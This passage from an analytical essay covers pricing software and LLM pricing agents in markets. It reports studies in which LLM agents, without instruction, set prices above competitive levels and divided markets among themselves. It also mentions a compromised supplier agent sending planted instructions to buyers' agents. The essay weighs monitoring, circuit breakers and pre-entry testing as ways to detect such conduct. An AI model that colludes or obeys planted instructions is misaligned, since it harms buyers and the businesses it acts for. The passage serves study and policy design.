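The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations and predates agents built on language models. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied the spread of pricing software from 2017. Stations don't announce when they adopt it, so the researchers looked for abrupt changes in behaviour, such as more price changes per day or faster responses to rivals. Better-run stations might be more likely to adopt the software, so the researchers used how widely each station's brand had adopted it to isolate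 its effect.

Margins rose only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station had adopted the software. If the software had merely made stations more efficient, margins should also have risen at stations without competitors.

The size of the increase is less clear, because the published abstract gives no percentages and other sources give different figures. Clark and Ershov (2023), who co-wrote the study, summarised the accepted version in an article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. They put the rise at roughly 15% for stations that adopted the software, and almost 40% in small markets where every station did. The older figures of 9% and 28%, which still circulate, come from a working paper by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020) with the same main title. For small markets, Reid and colleagues cite about 36%,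 and an MSI (2024) notice for a talk by Ershov gives 30%. A range of 30% to 40% is probably the most precise estimate possible for small markets.

The working paper also found that margins began to rise only about a year after every station in a market had adopted the software. This delay is consistent with the algorithms gradually learning not to undercut each other. After adoption, stations were also more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, according to Clark and Ershov. The researchers knew of no direct evidence that any of the companies had behaved anti-competitively.

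Language models seem to reach high prices faster. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put pricing agents in simulated markets with few sellers. The agents quickly set prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. Harmless-looking phrases in their instructions greatly affected how high prices went, and concern about starting a price war was part of the cause. In another simulation, reported in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents selling several products divided the market among themselves.

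The August 2026 version of Fish and colleagues' paper extends the results to auctions, which are closer to procurement because suppliers often bid for contracts. Suppliers' quotations are usually private, though, whereas petrol stations can see their rivals' prices at any time, so it is harder for a supplier's agent to match a rival's price cut. A marketplace that showed every seller the latest winning bids would remove this protection against collusion.

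### Who could watch the whole market?

A single buyer or seller sees too little of the market to detect this. Reid and colleagues recommend monitoring across all participants for signs such as synchronised price changes, bids that reinforce one another, and similar reactions by supposedly independent sellers.

The monitor would also need data on costs, because server suppliers may all raise their prices without colluding when memory chips become more expensive. The monitor could compare products for which every seller uses an agent with products for which only some do, as the petrol study did with local markets. A suspicious pattern would justify an investigation but would not prove collusion.

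Reid and colleagues also suggest automatic circuit breakers that suspend the agents involved. This seems too harsh for suspected collusion, since the sellers may be responding to the same rise in costs. Suspension makes more sense for fast feedback loops, such as when thousands of buying agents switch to the cheapest supplier at once, its price jumps, and they all move to the next one. A short pause would do little harm and could stop the cycle.

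Another option is to test agents before they enter a market. Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities could run pricing algorithms through simulated scenarios and flag those that punish rivals for cutting prices. They also describe proposals to regulate the pricing rules in the code. An agent built on a language model may have no such rules, so simulation looks more promising. The authority would have to use the seller's exact instructions, since small changes in wording can alter the result, and repeat the simulation whenever the seller changed its model.

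A marketplace already has the bids and prices needed for monitoring. But if it earns a percentage of each sale, it benefits from higher prices. A competition authority has no such interest and can demand documents, but it rarely receives live data from private markets. The most credible arrangement would have the marketplace supply the data and an authority, or an independent body answerable to one, analyse it.

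The monitor needs the actual prices, so it can't use the hashes that keep a shared log confidential. Collecting those prices may conflict with competition law. Clark and Ershov warn of "hub-and-spoke" arrangements, in which a software supplier collects data from rivals and helps them coordinate without ever speaking to each other. US tenants have accused RealPage, whose software helps landlords set rents, of doing this. A monitoring service that sent detailed prices back to its members could become the same kind of hub.

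The law is clearer about shared software than about independent agents. According to Clark and Ershov, a company that adopts pricing software on its own doesn't break competition law in most countries, because authorities look for communication between companies. California has since amended its law so that using shared pricing software may count as price-fixing if it leads rivals to charge a common rate, according to a news report on a lawsuit over Kalibrate's petrol-pricing software, republished by the campaign group Consumer Watchdog. Such a rule may not cover suppliers whose agents only run on the same language model, because they don't necessarily share any data.

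Publishing the prices wouldn't be safe either. Germany's petrol-price data made the study of its stations possible, but Clark and Ershov point out that price-disclosure policies also let algorithms train on rivals' prices and watch them constantly. The monitor should therefore receive current prices in confidence and publish only delayed totals or averages.

Cutting off access to data can backfire too. Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, studied petrol retailers after a legal settlement left one of them without the detailed data on rivals' prices that the others still received. Competition weakened, and the researchers explain that a retailer that can't follow its rivals closely is in effect committed to its own price, which raises margins across the market. An authority that restricts access should therefore keep monitoring prices afterwards.

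### Sharing reports of incidents

Companies can learn from each other's failures without sharing prices. Suppose the buyer's permissions software had a fault that stopped it from passing on the new limit. Every other customer of that software may have the same problem, but each would discover it only through its own bad deal. Reid and colleagues note that public databases mostly contain incidents that were already public, and that companies keep quiet about others to protect their reputation. They propose that a marketplace's rules require participants to share incident reports with each other.

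A useful report would describe the fault, the software versions, how the company found the fault and what fixed it. The server purchase could appear as "agent did not recheck its spending limit after a change", without mentioning the $14,500 or the supplier. Rivals could learn what the buyer pays from details such as "our agent paid this supplier 15% above its list price". The marketplace or another neutral body should therefore receive the full reports and remove names and prices before passing them on.

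Some warnings have to name the supplier. If its agent has been compromised and is sending planted instructions, its other customers need to know quickly. But a competitor could file a false report, and a group of buyers that jointly stopped dealing with a supplier could face questions under competition law. The neutral body could suspend the agent while checking the evidence, give the supplier a chance to respond, and let each customer decide whether to keep buying.

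The buyer would also worry that its report could help the seller in a dispute. The marketplace's rules could bar either company from using an incident report as evidence, while still requiring both to produce their original logs. The buyer could then warn others about the fault in its permissions system without weakening its case, and the arbitrator would still have all the evidence in the logs.
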